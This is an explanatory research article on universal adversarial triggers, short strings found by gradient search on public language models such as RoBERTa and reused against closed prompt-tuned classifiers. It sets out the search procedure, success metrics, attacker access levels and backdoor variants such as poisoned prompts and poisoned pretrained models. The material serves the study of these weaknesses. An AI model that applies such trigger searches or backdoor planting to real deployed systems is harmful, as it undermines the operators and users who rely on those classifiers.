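# Universal triggers found on public prompt-based models and reused against closed downstream models

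## Prompt-based models, triggers and what the attacker can see

A universal trigger is a short string of words or characters that makes a language model answer wrongly on most inputs it is added to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) named these strings in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Adding one three-word trigger to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. To find the trigger, they needed the classifier's gradients, the numbers that show how the output shifts with each small change to the input. Companies that sell access to a model don't normally share its gradients.

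Many task-specific models start from a public model that anyone can download. An attacker can search for a trigger on that public model (the source model) and then try it on the closed model built from it, whose weights, loss and gradients outsiders cannot inspect. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this against prompt-based classifiers in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. Whether the trigger works on the closed model depends first on how the operator adapted the public model.

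### Building a film-review classifier

Suppose a film website wants to sort reviews into positive and negative, and has only thirty-two labelled reviews. It will start from a pre-trained model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built one of the best known, *BERT*, by training it to fill in missing words. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides. They replaced most of the picked tokens with a blank and one in ten with a random word, and left one in ten unchanged. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and nobody had to label it. Xu and colleagues searched for triggers on RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind.

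In conventional fine-tuning, the website adds a new classification layer. The model turns each input into one vector per position, and Devlin and colleagues use the vector at a special first position as a summary of the whole passage. The new layer maps that vector to the labels, and training adjusts the new layer and all the old weights together. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, point out that a two-label task on the large version of RoBERTa adds 2,048 new weights. These weights start from random values, and 32 reviews are little data for training them.

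Prompt-based fine-tuning avoids the new layer by turning the task back into filling a blank. It needs two things, for which Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, gave the definitions. A template (they say "pattern") takes the input and returns a text with exactly one blank in it. A verbalizer assigns a word to each label. Take an example from Gao and colleagues, the review "No reason to watch it." The template turns it into

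> No reason to watch it. It was ____.

and the verbalizer assigns "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The probability of a label $y$ for a review $x$ is then the probability of its word in the blank:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_{v(y)} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}})}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(\mathbf{w}_{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}})}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}}$ is the model's vector at the blank, $v(y)$ is the label's word, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $\mathbf{w}_u$ is the model's existing output vector for the word $u$. The formula adds no new parameters, so training on the thirty-two reviews adjusts the existing weights to make the right word more probable. Schick and Schütze normalize over only the label words instead of the whole vocabulary, which doesn't change the order of the two labels.

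An attacker has to reverse that order. If a trigger makes the model predict "here" in the blank instead of "great", the review still counts as positive as long as "great" scores above "terrible". So a trigger can change the model's prediction for the missing word without changing the classifier's answer.

A pilot experiment that Gao and colleagues ran for a different purpose gives some evidence of how close the tuned model stays to the public one. With sixteen training examples per label, using "great" and "terrible" as the label words gave 92.7% accuracy on a film-review set, against 81.4% for conventional fine-tuning. When they swapped the two words, so that the model had to learn to write "terrible" about good films, accuracy fell to 83.2%. The meanings the model learned in pre-training evidently account for part of the accuracy. But "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative still reached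 91.5%, and even the swapped pair did slightly better than conventional fine-tuning. Thirty-two examples are enough to move the model a good way from its pre-trained behaviour, which should worry an attacker who relies on that behaviour.

Schick and Schütze describe the tuned model as still a language model at its core, and they mixed a small amount of the original word-filling objective into the tuning to stop it from forgetting. Their full procedure then uses several prompt-based models to label a large amount of unlabelled text, and trains a conventional classifier on those labels. A website that followed the full procedure would have used prompts in training but would answer its users with a conventionally fine-tuned model, and an outsider could not easily tell which kind of model it was using.

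In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) leave the model's weights unchanged and instead train a soft prompt, a few vectors placed before the input's word vectors. A five-vector soft prompt for an 11-billion-parameter model has 20,480 numbers per task. On a model of that size, soft prompts matched full tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, but on smaller models they did worse than full tuning. If the film website used a soft prompt on a public model, the attacker could download the weights that classify the reviews and would lack only the prompt's few vectors.

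The website could also skip training and write an instruction in plain words, as users of GPT-3 did. This was less accurate, at least at the time. Lester and colleagues cite a SuperGLUE score of 71.8 for GPT-3 with a written prompt and some examples, against 89.3 for a much smaller tuned model. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) uses "prompt-based learning" for methods with or without training, so the term "prompt-based model" doesn't tell the reader whether all of the model's weights were changed or none were. "Prompt-based fine-tuning" is narrower and means using a template and training the whole model.

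### Three senses of "universal"

Wallace and colleagues define their trigger by the following search problem:

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\, L\big(\tilde{y},\, f(t; x)\big) \right]$$

The string $t$ is placed before an input $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and the loss $L$ is small when the model gives that label. Because the formula minimizes the average loss, a "universal" trigger should work on many inputs but isn't guaranteed to work on any particular one. Triggers also vary in how many inputs they work on. In the film-review experiment, adding one word lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, three words to 29.1% and ten words to 13%.

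The formula leaves out a condition that the experiments need, which is that the trigger must not change what the text says. Adding "amazing" to a bad review may well turn the classifier's answer to positive, but it also changes the review's meaning, so the new answer wouldn't show a weakness in the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore barred words that express sentiment. The line is harder to draw for another kind of model they attacked, which judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow, though a human reader might agree that "nobody" changes the meaning of some of those pairs. For pairs that really were contradictions, the best trigger words lowered the accuracy of the three tested models by only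 8 to 19 points on average, so a trigger can be universal for one label and weak for another.

All of this concerns universality across inputs, meaning that one string works on many texts given to one model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still uses "universal" in this sense, for a single sequence that works on any input to the attacked model.

Xu and colleagues call their triggers "more universal" because the same string should work across tasks, on film reviews as well as on fake news or hate speech, and the attacker need not know which task the model performs or what its labels are. But an attacker who doesn't know the labels can't deliberately turn positive into negative, as with a 2019-style trigger. They can only push the model away from the right word and hope that the wrong label comes out.

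The third sense is universality across models, usually called transfer, where the same string misleads models with different weights or a different design. It does not follow from the other two. A string could fool ten film-review classifiers but not a hate-speech filter, or it could work on every task when the model is built on RoBERTa and fail on all of them when it is built on BERT. Each kind of universality therefore has to be tested separately.

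### How to count a success

For classifiers the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(t) = \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D'} \mathbb{1}\big( F(x \oplus t \oplus p) \neq y \big)$$

where $D'$ is the set of inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, $p$ is the template, $\oplus$ means joining texts together, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the label comes out wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose the website's classifier gets 900 out of 1,000 reviews right, and the trigger flips 450 of those 900. The ASR is 50%. What happens to the other 100 reviews does not enter into it.

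When a paper reports only the fall in accuracy, we can roughly estimate the ASR from it. The three-word trigger cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, so it must have flipped at least 57.1 of every 86.2 correct answers, which is an ASR of at least 66%.

Two attacks with the same ASR may differ a good deal because the rules for counting successes vary. Xu and colleagues count an input as a success if any trigger in a set flips it, and their main tests use a set of three. If each trigger flipped 20% of reviews independently of the others, the set would score 49%. That score fairly describes an attacker who can post a review three times, each with a different trigger, but it overstates what a single attempt would achieve.

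On one of the two film-review datasets, Xu and colleagues found that strings of five random words, again with three tries, flipped 33.0% of the correct answers, while their best set of triggers flipped 62.6%. On the other dataset, random words flipped 8.1% and the best set of triggers flipped 50.2%. Random words did a little more than half as well as the best triggers on the first dataset, so much of a high ASR can come from a classifier whose answers are easily changed.

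For attacks that aim at one particular label, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count every output that matches the target as a success. If the target is "negative" and half of the test reviews are already negative, an accurate classifier will give the attack a success rate of about 50% with no trigger present, unless the tester removes those reviews first.

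### Levels of access

Attackers differ in what they can get from the target before they strike. From the most to the least:

- Gradients. The attacker holds the model itself, can compute how each token affects the output and can follow the slope towards a wrong answer. The usual name for this is white-box access.
- Output probabilities. The attacker sends a review and gets back, say, "87% positive". No slope is available, but the attacker can see that one string brought the figure down to 80% and another to 60%, and build on the better one.
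- Answers only. Each query returns "positive" or "negative". Until a string actually flips the label, the attacker learns nothing about whether it came close.
- No contact before the attack. The attacker prepares everything elsewhere, and the target's first sight of the trigger is the attack itself.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them in a similar way, adding a level for interfaces that return probabilities for only the few most likely labels. They treat having no interactive access as the hardest setting, and give the example of an attacker who writes malware to evade a detector but cannot test it on that detector.

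The term "black-box" covers many levels of access short of gradients. Suya and colleagues apply it both to query attacks, which search by sending many inputs to the target and reading its replies, and to transfer attacks, which take a string or image prepared on another model and use it unchanged. Other papers use different definitions. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) reserves "black-box" for an attacker who can ask for labels and calls one without any access "blind". *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses "black-box" only for an attacker without queries. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classes query attacks as "gray-box" and only transfer attacks as "black-box". In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020), "grey-box" means full access to a public model plus queries to the classifier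 built on it. A claim that a trigger works "in the black-box setting" therefore means little without the number and kind of queries. According to Xu and colleagues, ordinary attacks on text classifiers often need hundreds of queries for a single input.

The ladder ranks what an attacker knows, which is not a reliable measure of danger. More access can never hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it, but known attacks don't necessarily get stronger with each step. In tests on models that handle images and text, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a score that falls as the attack gets stronger. Transfer without any access brought the score down to 0.571 on average, while a search that used only the target's labels brought it down to 0.601. Transfer did more damage than the label-only search in most pairs, but none of these reversals was individually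 statistically significant, and the transfer attack was an unusually strong version. White-box attacks did the most damage in ten of twelve pairs. Suya and colleagues also found that their best attack with access to a few probabilities did worse than existing attacks that saw only the label.

Papers differ in what they assume an attacker without contact with the target knows about the task. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) bars the attacker from querying the target while preparing the attack, but provides one or more complete source models. In *PubDef* (2023), the attacker has every public model trained for the same task and may submit more than one finished attack, as long as no search takes place. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) allows no contact with the target at all, but provides a labelled training set for the task, on which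 the attacker trains a substitute.

The attacker in the trigger experiments of Xu and colleagues, and later of Xu and Wang, knows less about the task and possibly more about the model. He has no labelled reviews or film-review classifier, only a public model and a lot of plain text. But in the simplest case, the website built its classifier from that same public model, which gives him a large advantage. A "closed" model can be a private copy of a public model, adjusted using thirty-two reviews, or a model that a company trained from scratch and never released. Success against the first kind is weak evidence about the second.

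The tests also relaxed the no-contact rule slightly. Xu and colleagues have one set of triggers for templates where the blank comes before the text and another for templates where it comes after, and they used whichever set fitted the template. An attacker who knew nothing about the website's template would have to try both sets, six triggers instead of three.

### Four things that "poisoning" can mean

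Because a trigger does its damage when it arrives in an input, people sometimes call that input poisoned. They also use the word for attacks on the model itself. Fendley and colleagues, who collected 65 papers on poisoning language models, say the term is underspecified and include only attacks that interfere with training or tuning. There are four separate acts to distinguish.

The attacker can corrupt an input at run time, for example by adding the trigger to a review they write for the film website. This is an adversarial trigger because it exploits an existing weakness and leaves the model, its prompt and its training data unchanged. Fendley and colleagues would not count this as poisoning.

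The attacker can supply a corrupted prompt. *TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this scenario. The website downloads a ready-made prompt for film reviews from a sharing site, and somebody has written that prompt so that reviews containing a certain string are classified as "negative". The attack changes no weights, so strictly speaking it does not poison the model. Xue and colleagues respond that a prompt, once fixed for a task, works like an extension of the model's parameters. This argument seems only partly right to me, since an operator can read a text prompt and replace it in a minute. It is stronger for soft prompts, which consist of trained numbers that nobody can read.

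The attacker can corrupt the tuning data, which Fendley and colleagues call data poisoning. Some of the reviews used to train the website's classifier contain the trigger and a wrong label, and the classifier learns to connect the two. The website's operator runs the training with his own procedure.

An attacker can also release a corrupted model, which Xu and colleagues call model poisoning. They tested this by training RoBERTa further on 30,000 sentences, so that the vector at the blank would move to a fixed position whenever one of six rare tokens appeared in the text. They could not know which label a later user would attach to which region, so they spread the six positions apart, in opposite directions or at right angles, to cover as many labels as possible. After further training on top of the poisoned model, the tokens flipped an average of 99.5% of correct answers across six tasks,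 again counting an attack as successful if any one of several triggers worked. The classifiers performed about as well as before on clean inputs.

In the last three cases, the string is a backdoor trigger, meaning it works because somebody altered the model, its prompt or its training data. The 99.5% figure shows that a connection an attacker deliberately planted in the pre-trained model can survive prompt-based fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether an accidental weakness would survive, and such a weakness might be much more fragile.

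### Cases that fit badly

The definitions hold up for most published attacks, but a few are awkward.

In TrojLLM, the attacker finds the trigger by querying the victim's own interface. He sends a few labelled examples with candidate strings and rewards each candidate according to how far the probability of the wanted label exceeds that of the next best label. This is a query attack, and it needs an interface that returns probabilities, not just "positive" or "negative". The resulting string is also an adversarial trigger at this stage, because nobody has tampered with anything. It becomes a backdoor trigger when the attacker composes a poisoned prompt around it. If he then tries the same string unchanged on another company's model, he is carrying out a transfer attack. A success rate measured at one of these stages is weak evidence about the others.

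When an attacker optimises a trigger on a public model and then plants it in training data, the trigger may work because of an existing weakness or because of the planting. To find out which, one can train a second copy of the classifier on clean data and try the same trigger on it. Suppose the trigger flips 40% of answers on the clean copy and 95% on the corrupted one. The planting then accounts for the difference, and the attacker could have flipped the first 40% without it. A report that gives only the 95% figure doesn't show how much the planting contributed.

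*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that uses both queries and transfer. The attacker queries the target for labels on synthetic inputs, trains a substitute on those labels, prepares the attack on the substitute, and then transfers it to the target. The companion work *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends this to substitutes of quite different types. Suya and colleagues call attacks that use both a substitute and queries "hybrid", which fits this procedure better than "query" or "transfer" alone.

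Many of the triggers that Xu and colleagues found are leftover website text, such as button labels and scraps of code. From their appearance, the researchers conclude that uncleaned web pages in the pre-training text taught the model false connections. If they are right, the training data caused the weakness, as in data poisoning, but no attacker put it there. These still count as adversarial triggers because the classification depends on what the attacker did, not on the model's inner workings. Inspecting a model may therefore never reveal whether a given weakness was an accident.

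### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a trigger from a public model to work on a closed one runs as follows.

1. A short string found on the source model misleads that model on most inputs.
2. Tuning for a task leaves the weakness in place.
3. A closed model built on another base shares the weakness.
4. The string reaches the closed model intact.

If all four hold, an attacker who has never touched the website's classifier can post a review and expect the wrong label.

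The first premise is the easiest to check, since the attacker has the source model at hand. Here, "misleads" means that the strings Xu and colleagues look for make the public model fail to restore missing words in ordinary text. This model has not yet been trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so whether a wrong word leads to a wrong label is part of the second premise.

The second premise began as a hypothesis by Xu and colleagues that whatever misleads the pre-trained model can also mislead the models others tune from it, because both fill blanks using the same output vectors. How similar the models are depends on the type of tuning. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged but puts unfamiliar vectors before every input. Conventional fine-tuning removes the blank, and in that setting Xu and colleagues could not find triggers that did much better than random words. The premise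 can therefore be judged true or false only for a specified type of tuning.

The attack does not need the third premise if the website tuned the same model that the attacker downloaded. The premise matters when the bases differ, or when the attacker cannot find out whether they do. It is also hard to test separately. Testing whether a trigger found on RoBERTa works on a film-review classifier built from BERT requires tuning BERT first, so a failure could come from the tuning or from the change of base. A success supports both premises, but only for that pair of models.

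The fourth is unrelated to the shared weakness but can still defeat the attack. The website may run a filter that deletes words that look out of place, as strings of leftover web page text do in a film review. It may also cut long reviews short or correct their spelling, which can remove the trigger even if nobody had security in mind. The trigger's position also matters. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the trigger is always at the edge of the review, next to the template. A reviewer can reach that spot with the first or last words of the review but cannot see it from outside.

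In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates a weakness rather than finding an existing one. To do this, he needs the operator to accept a model, a prompt or a batch of training data from him.

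## How a trigger is found on a public model

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues started with a neutral string, such as "the the the", and added it to a batch of positive film reviews. They computed the gradient of the loss for the label "negative" and used it to estimate which replacements for the three words would make that label more likely. They swapped those in and repeated the process with further batches. The search on their sentiment classifier produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Restarts from random strings ended at about the same loss, so they concluded that a model has many effective triggers.

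Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, ran nearly the same search for the opposite purpose. To find out how much an untuned RoBERTa had already learned about sentiment, they put a few extra tokens between the review and the blank, and searched for tokens that made the correct label more likely. With their best string, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", the untuned model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a prompt they had written by hand. The helpful string looks as much like nonsense as the harmful one because neither search rewards grammar. Gibberish is therefore a sign that somebody optimised the text, but it doesn't show their purpose.

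Both searches need labelled examples of the task, a drawback that Shin and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker of the film website has none.

### A search on plain text

Xu and colleagues got around this by attacking the one task that every public model of this kind has already learned, filling in a missing word. Take any sentence, say "The river reaches the sea near the old harbour", and hide the word "river". The attacker now has a question and its correct answer without having labelled anything. They add a candidate trigger to the sentence and look at the probability that the public model still gives to "river". Over a collection $D'$ of such sentences, they try to make this number as low as possible:

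$$L(t) = \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{(x', y) \in D'} \log F(x', t)_y$$

Here $x'$ is a sentence with a blank, $y$ is the hidden word, $t$ is the trigger, and $F(x', t)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ when the trigger is in the sentence. Although $L$ usually stands for a loss that training minimizes, here training maximizes $L$ and the attacker minimizes it. A value of 0 would mean that the model gives every hidden word a probability of 100%, while −2.3 corresponds to a probability of 10% and −4.6 to 1%.

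The formula contains no labels, template or classifier, so the attacker needs only the model and some text. Xu and colleagues used 512 examples from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to find each trigger. Wallace and colleagues had suggested such task-agnostic triggers as future work.

One drawback is that the attacker cannot aim at a particular label. The logarithm is another, because a trigger that lowers a hidden word's probability from 90% to 9% gets the same credit as one that lowers another's from 1% to 0.1%, although in the second case the model was already predicting something else. The average log probability can therefore fall a good deal while the model's top prediction changes on few sentences.

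### One swap, worked by hand

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings. Even improving the string one position at a time would take 50,000 runs of the model per position, so the attacker needs a way to pick out the few replacements worth testing that takes much less compute.

Wallace and colleagues took their method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which changed single characters in news stories to make a classifier assign them the wrong topic. One forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) gave an estimate of the effect of every possible swap. Calculating the exact effects would have taken a separate forward pass for each swap.

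For triggers, the estimate works like this. The model represents each token as a vector, its embedding. Replacing the token $t_i$ with $t_i'$ moves the input from one vector to another, and the gradient gives the slope of $L$ at the starting point. The predicted change is the move multiplied by the slope:

$$\Delta L \approx (\mathbf{e}_{t_i'} - \mathbf{e}_{t_i})^{T}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_{t_i}} L$$

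Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the current token has the embedding $(1, 1)$ and the gradient there is $(0.5, -1)$. The vocabulary contains two possible replacements, A at $(0, 2)$ and B at $(2, 0)$.

- Moving to A is a step of $(0,2) - (1,1) = (-1, 1)$. The predicted change is $(-1)(0.5) + (1)(-1) = -1.5$.
- Moving to B is a step of $(2,0) - (1,1) = (1, -1)$. The predicted change is $(1)(0.5) + (-1)(-1) = +1.5$.

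The attacker wants $L$ to fall, so A is the better swap. If the batch were a single sentence and the model gave its hidden word a probability of 40%, a fall of 1.5 in $L$ would lower that probability to about 9%. Swap B should make the hidden word easier to guess, which is the effect Shin and colleagues wanted.

The −1.5 is only a forecast, because the gradient gives the slope at $(1, 1)$ and the slope can change on the way to A. Suppose that going a fraction $s$ of the way to A changes $L$ by $-1.5s + 2s^2$. A tenth of the way along, the change is −0.13, close to the predicted −0.15. At A itself the change is +0.5, so the swap that looked best has helped the model. An attacker on an image classifier could stop a tenth of the way along by changing each pixel slightly, but there is no token a tenth of the way between two words. An attacker on a text model therefore has to put A into the string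 and run the model forward to measure $L$.

Trigger searches also apply the estimate to larger changes than Ebrahimi and colleagues did when they swapped whole words. To preserve the sentence's meaning, they allowed only replacements with the same part of speech and very similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.8). This left them with just 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. A trigger has no meaning to preserve, so the search can swap in any token from the vocabulary, and the linear estimate is less reliable when the new token's embedding is far from the old one's.

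It is unclear how often the forecast is wrong, since these papers don't compare predicted changes with actual ones. Wallace and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They varied how many top-ranked candidates they tested with a real forward pass, and found that testing more "greatly improves results". If the top-ranked candidate were usually the best, testing others would add little.

### Re-scoring and beam search

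The full procedure of Xu and colleagues combines the cheap estimate with the real check:

1. Start with one random string of three or five tokens.
2. Draw a batch of 16 examples from the 512.
3. At the first position of the string, compute the gradient and list the five tokens with the largest predicted fall in $L$.
4. Insert each of the five in turn and calculate the real value of $L$ on the batch.
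5. Keep the five best strings, including old ones that beat the new ones, and move to the next position. From now on, do steps 3 and 4 for each of the five.
6. After the last position, draw a new batch and begin again at the first. Stop after one pass through the 512 examples.

Keeping several strings at once is called beam search. It helps when a token is only second best now but combines well with a token that the search will add later. Once the beam is full, the attacker scores thirty strings at each position, five old and twenty-five new. One pass through the examples takes 32 batches, so a three-token trigger requires scoring just under 2,900 strings. Computing time is hardly an obstacle to this attack. Xu and Wang's search, which has the same structure with one more term in the objective, took about half an hour for three tokens and an hour for five on a single graphics processor of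 a type common in research.

Beam search may not have been the best use of the effort. Wallace and colleagues found that it substantially improved attacks on question-answering models but did little or nothing for attacks on classifiers. For film reviews, they kept only one string and tested twenty candidates at each position. Xu and colleagues kept five strings and tested five candidates for each, which is about the same total.

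Shin and colleagues also did more to avoid choosing a string that had done well by chance. They listed candidates on one batch, compared them on a second, and returned the string that did best on withheld data. Xu and colleagues use the same 16 examples to list candidates and to compare them, and return whichever string leads after the last batch. Some strings may have won because they suited those 16 examples. This should make the triggers weaker, since a better string may have dropped out of the beam earlier. It doesn't inflate the success rates on classifiers, which were measured on entirely different texts.

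### Before or after the blank

Xu and colleagues searched for a separate set of triggers for each side of the blank, because a trigger that works on one side may not work on the other. The trigger sits between the review and the template, so it comes after the blank when the template comes before the review, and before the blank when the template comes after it.

They imitated both layouts in the Wikipedia text. For the first, they hid a word from the first 10% of the passage and inserted the trigger after it, with zero to four words in between. For the second, they hid a word from the last 10% and inserted the trigger before it, with the same range of gaps. Templates often have a word or a full stop between the blank and the review, and varying the gap presumably keeps a trigger from depending on one exact distance. They also searched for all-purpose triggers on a mixture of both layouts.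 When they later tried the triggers on tuned classifiers, the position-specific triggers had a larger advantage over the all-purpose ones at three tokens than at five.

The search makes only one small assumption about how people build prompt-based classifiers, which is that the blank lies near one end of the text. It did not cover templates that put the blank in the middle of a review or triggers placed deep inside one.

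### How far the public model is misled

Premise 1 was that a short string found on the source model makes that model wrong on most inputs. This is well established for the classifiers of 2019, at least for some labels. Besides the attack on positive reviews, Wallace and colleagues searched for a three-word string that would make the model classify negative reviews as positive. The string they found cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. They measured both results on the model they had searched, using reviews that were not part of the search.

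The corresponding measurement is missing for triggers found on plain text. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the untuned RoBERTa restores a hidden word, either with or without a trigger in the sentence. After the search, they go straight to testing tuned classifiers, as do Xu and Wang. A simple experiment would count the untuned model's correct guesses on a few thousand fresh sentences with no added string, with random tokens and with the trigger. The random tokens are needed for comparison because any junk next to a blank probably makes the word harder to guess, and premise 1 is interesting only if the trigger lowers accuracy much more than junk does.

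Without that experiment, the evidence that triggers mislead the untuned public model is indirect. The search accepts a new string only if it scores better on the current batch, so $L$ must have fallen, though by an unknown amount. *AutoPrompt* shows that a few odd tokens near the blank can change what an untuned RoBERTa predicts there, so other tokens can probably do harm. But its six-point gain over the hand-written prompt is not all due to the tokens. The method also chose several label words for each label, and going from one word to three added about ten points for RoBERTa in the paper's tests. The best evidence comes from tuned classifiers, where the triggers flipped many more answers than random words did. It would be strange if strings found on the public model misled models tuned from it but not the public model itself.

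So premise 1 is probably true in the weak sense that such strings disrupt the public model more than random strings do. It is unknown whether they make the model fail on most inputs.

### Website leftovers

Most of the eighteen triggers that Xu and colleagues published are the leftover website text mentioned earlier. Words such as "Share", "Email", "Replay" and "Copy" turn up repeatedly, along with "JavaScript" and a fragment of the code that embeds one page in another. Two contain "edit" beside a square bracket, like the link next to section headings on Wikipedia. A few don't fit the pattern, and at least two of the three-token triggers meant to go before the blank could be pieces of ordinary prose.

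Their explanation, that RoBERTa learned false associations from uncleaned web pages, is plausible but untested. They did not count how often these words occur in the training text or check what appears next to them, nor did they train a model on cleaned text to see whether the triggers disappear.

Wallace and colleagues suspected that their triggers for sentence pairs exploited accidental patterns in the training set, where some words occur mainly in pairs with one label. They measured how strongly each word was associated with each label. Most of the trigger words ranked near the top, and "nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction. They then chose words without any gradient search, taking those most associated with contradiction and adding them to pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. One model's accuracy on those pairs fell from about 89% to between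 1% and 4%.

The same test gave a different result for question-answering models. Some trigger words, such as "because" for questions beginning with "why", were strongly associated with the right kind of answer, but others never occurred near one. Strings built from the most strongly associated words did only slightly better than inserting the false answer alone. Simple word associations therefore could not fully explain the triggers for these models, even though an example like "because" might suggest that they would. This is a reason not to accept the web-page explanation just because it looks plausible.

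A rival explanation is that optimisation favours tokens the model has rarely seen. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) started from natural prompts and searched for other token strings that produce similar continuations. In the two models where they could compare the results with the training text, the optimised strings relied more on rare tokens than the natural prompts did. They suggest that rare tokens are undertrained, which may give them a stronger signal in the search. "Email" and "Share" are not rare on the web, but some of the longer triggers do contain odd fragments of words. The comparison is loose because Melamed and colleagues studied models that write text from left to right, and they were trying to preserve the output, whereas triggers are meant to spoil it.

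Another possibility is that the association is correct. On real web pages, a row of button labels often marks the end of an article, and the text after it may be unrelated to the text before it. A model that learned to expect a break there would be right about web pages but would guess badly when someone put the labels in the middle of a review. This explanation is also conjecture. Retraining on cleaned text would not distinguish it from Xu and colleagues' explanation, because both predict that the triggers would weaken. It should distinguish these two explanations from the rare-token explanation, provided the cleaning left rare tokens as rare as before.

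### Asking for natural wording

A row of button labels in a film review is easy to notice. Xu and Wang therefore added a second term to the objective, which rewards strings whose tokens follow plausibly from one another:

$$L(t) = L_{\text{adv}}(t) + \alpha L_{\text{sem}}(t), \qquad L_{\text{sem}}(t) = -\frac{1}{l-1} \sum_{i=2}^{l} F(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the mean log-probability defined earlier, and $l$ is the number of tokens in the trigger. $L_{\text{sem}}$ is the average probability that the public model gives each token based on the tokens before it, with a minus sign because the search minimises the total. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much naturalness counts, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the earlier search. One trigger has to work for all texts, so Xu and Wang required only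 that its tokens fit each other, not that they fit the review.

Suppose one string lowers the mean log-probability to −3.0 and its tokens have an average probability of 1%, while a second lowers it only to −2.9 but its tokens average 31%. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are −3.001 and −2.931, so the clumsier first string has the lower, better total. With a weight of 0.5, they are −3.005 and −3.055, so the smoother second string is better. The totals are equal at a weight of one third.

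Xu and Wang tried weights between 0.001 and 1, and the lower weights seem to give $L_{\text{sem}}$ very little influence. $L_{\text{sem}}$ averages probabilities rather than their logarithms, so it lies between −1 and 0. With a weight of 0.05, it can change the total loss by at most 0.05, while a single swap may change $L_{\text{adv}}$ by much more. Even making a token a hundred times more likely, from 0.0001 to 0.01, changes its contribution by only about 0.01 before weighting. If their code follows the printed formula, then at small weights $L_{\text{sem}}$ mostly decides between strings with nearly equal $L_{\text{adv}}$.

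They judged the result in two ways. In one test, ChatGPT saw the same text with a trigger from each method and chose the more natural version, with 300 texts for each of four tasks. It chose the new method in 74% to 93% of cases for five-token triggers. For three-token triggers, the figure was 90% on film reviews but only 52% on news topics, which is indistinguishable from chance with 300 texts. The other test used a separate model to turn the text into vectors before and after the trigger was added, then compared them to measure how similar the meaning was. Because this score covers the whole text, an ungrammatical trigger can still score well, especially in a long review.

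The strings have fewer stray symbols and tend to keep to one subject, such as space travel or video games. Some of the seven-token ones could pass for pieces of headlines, but many strings still contain "Advertisement", "Loading" or "View". The triggers they are compared with read like lists of button labels, so being more natural than those is a weak test. Xu and Wang concede that their triggers fall short in human evaluations.

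Making triggers more natural should make them somewhat less successful. Xu and Wang measured this trade-off on classifiers tuned from RoBERTa, not on the public model itself, and found that a higher weight on naturalness generally meant smoother strings and fewer flipped answers. Yet on each of the six tasks, at least one weight above zero beat the original method. The original search minimises only $L_{\text{adv}}$, and adding a second goal could not help a perfect search lower it further. So either the search regularly misses the best strings, or a low $L_{\text{adv}}$ on Wikipedia text imperfectly predicts flipped labels. Choosing the best of several weights after seeing the results would also favour the new method by chance.

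Song, Yu and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), sought readable triggers by generating a whole phrase at once instead of swapping tokens one by one. Xu and Wang object that earlier attempts at readable triggers either weakened the attack or had never been tested on prompt-based models.

The small 2026 project *Universal Adversarial Triggers* adds a part-of-speech filter to the search of Wallace and colleagues, so a three-word trigger must follow a pattern such as adverb, adjective, noun. It also subtracts a penalty for perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the string is according to the language model GPT-2. Perplexities ran up to 100,000 and the classifier's loss up to about 5, so the penalty multiplies perplexity by 0.00005 to bring both into the same range. The resulting phrases are grammatical and cut a sentiment classifier's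 accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%.

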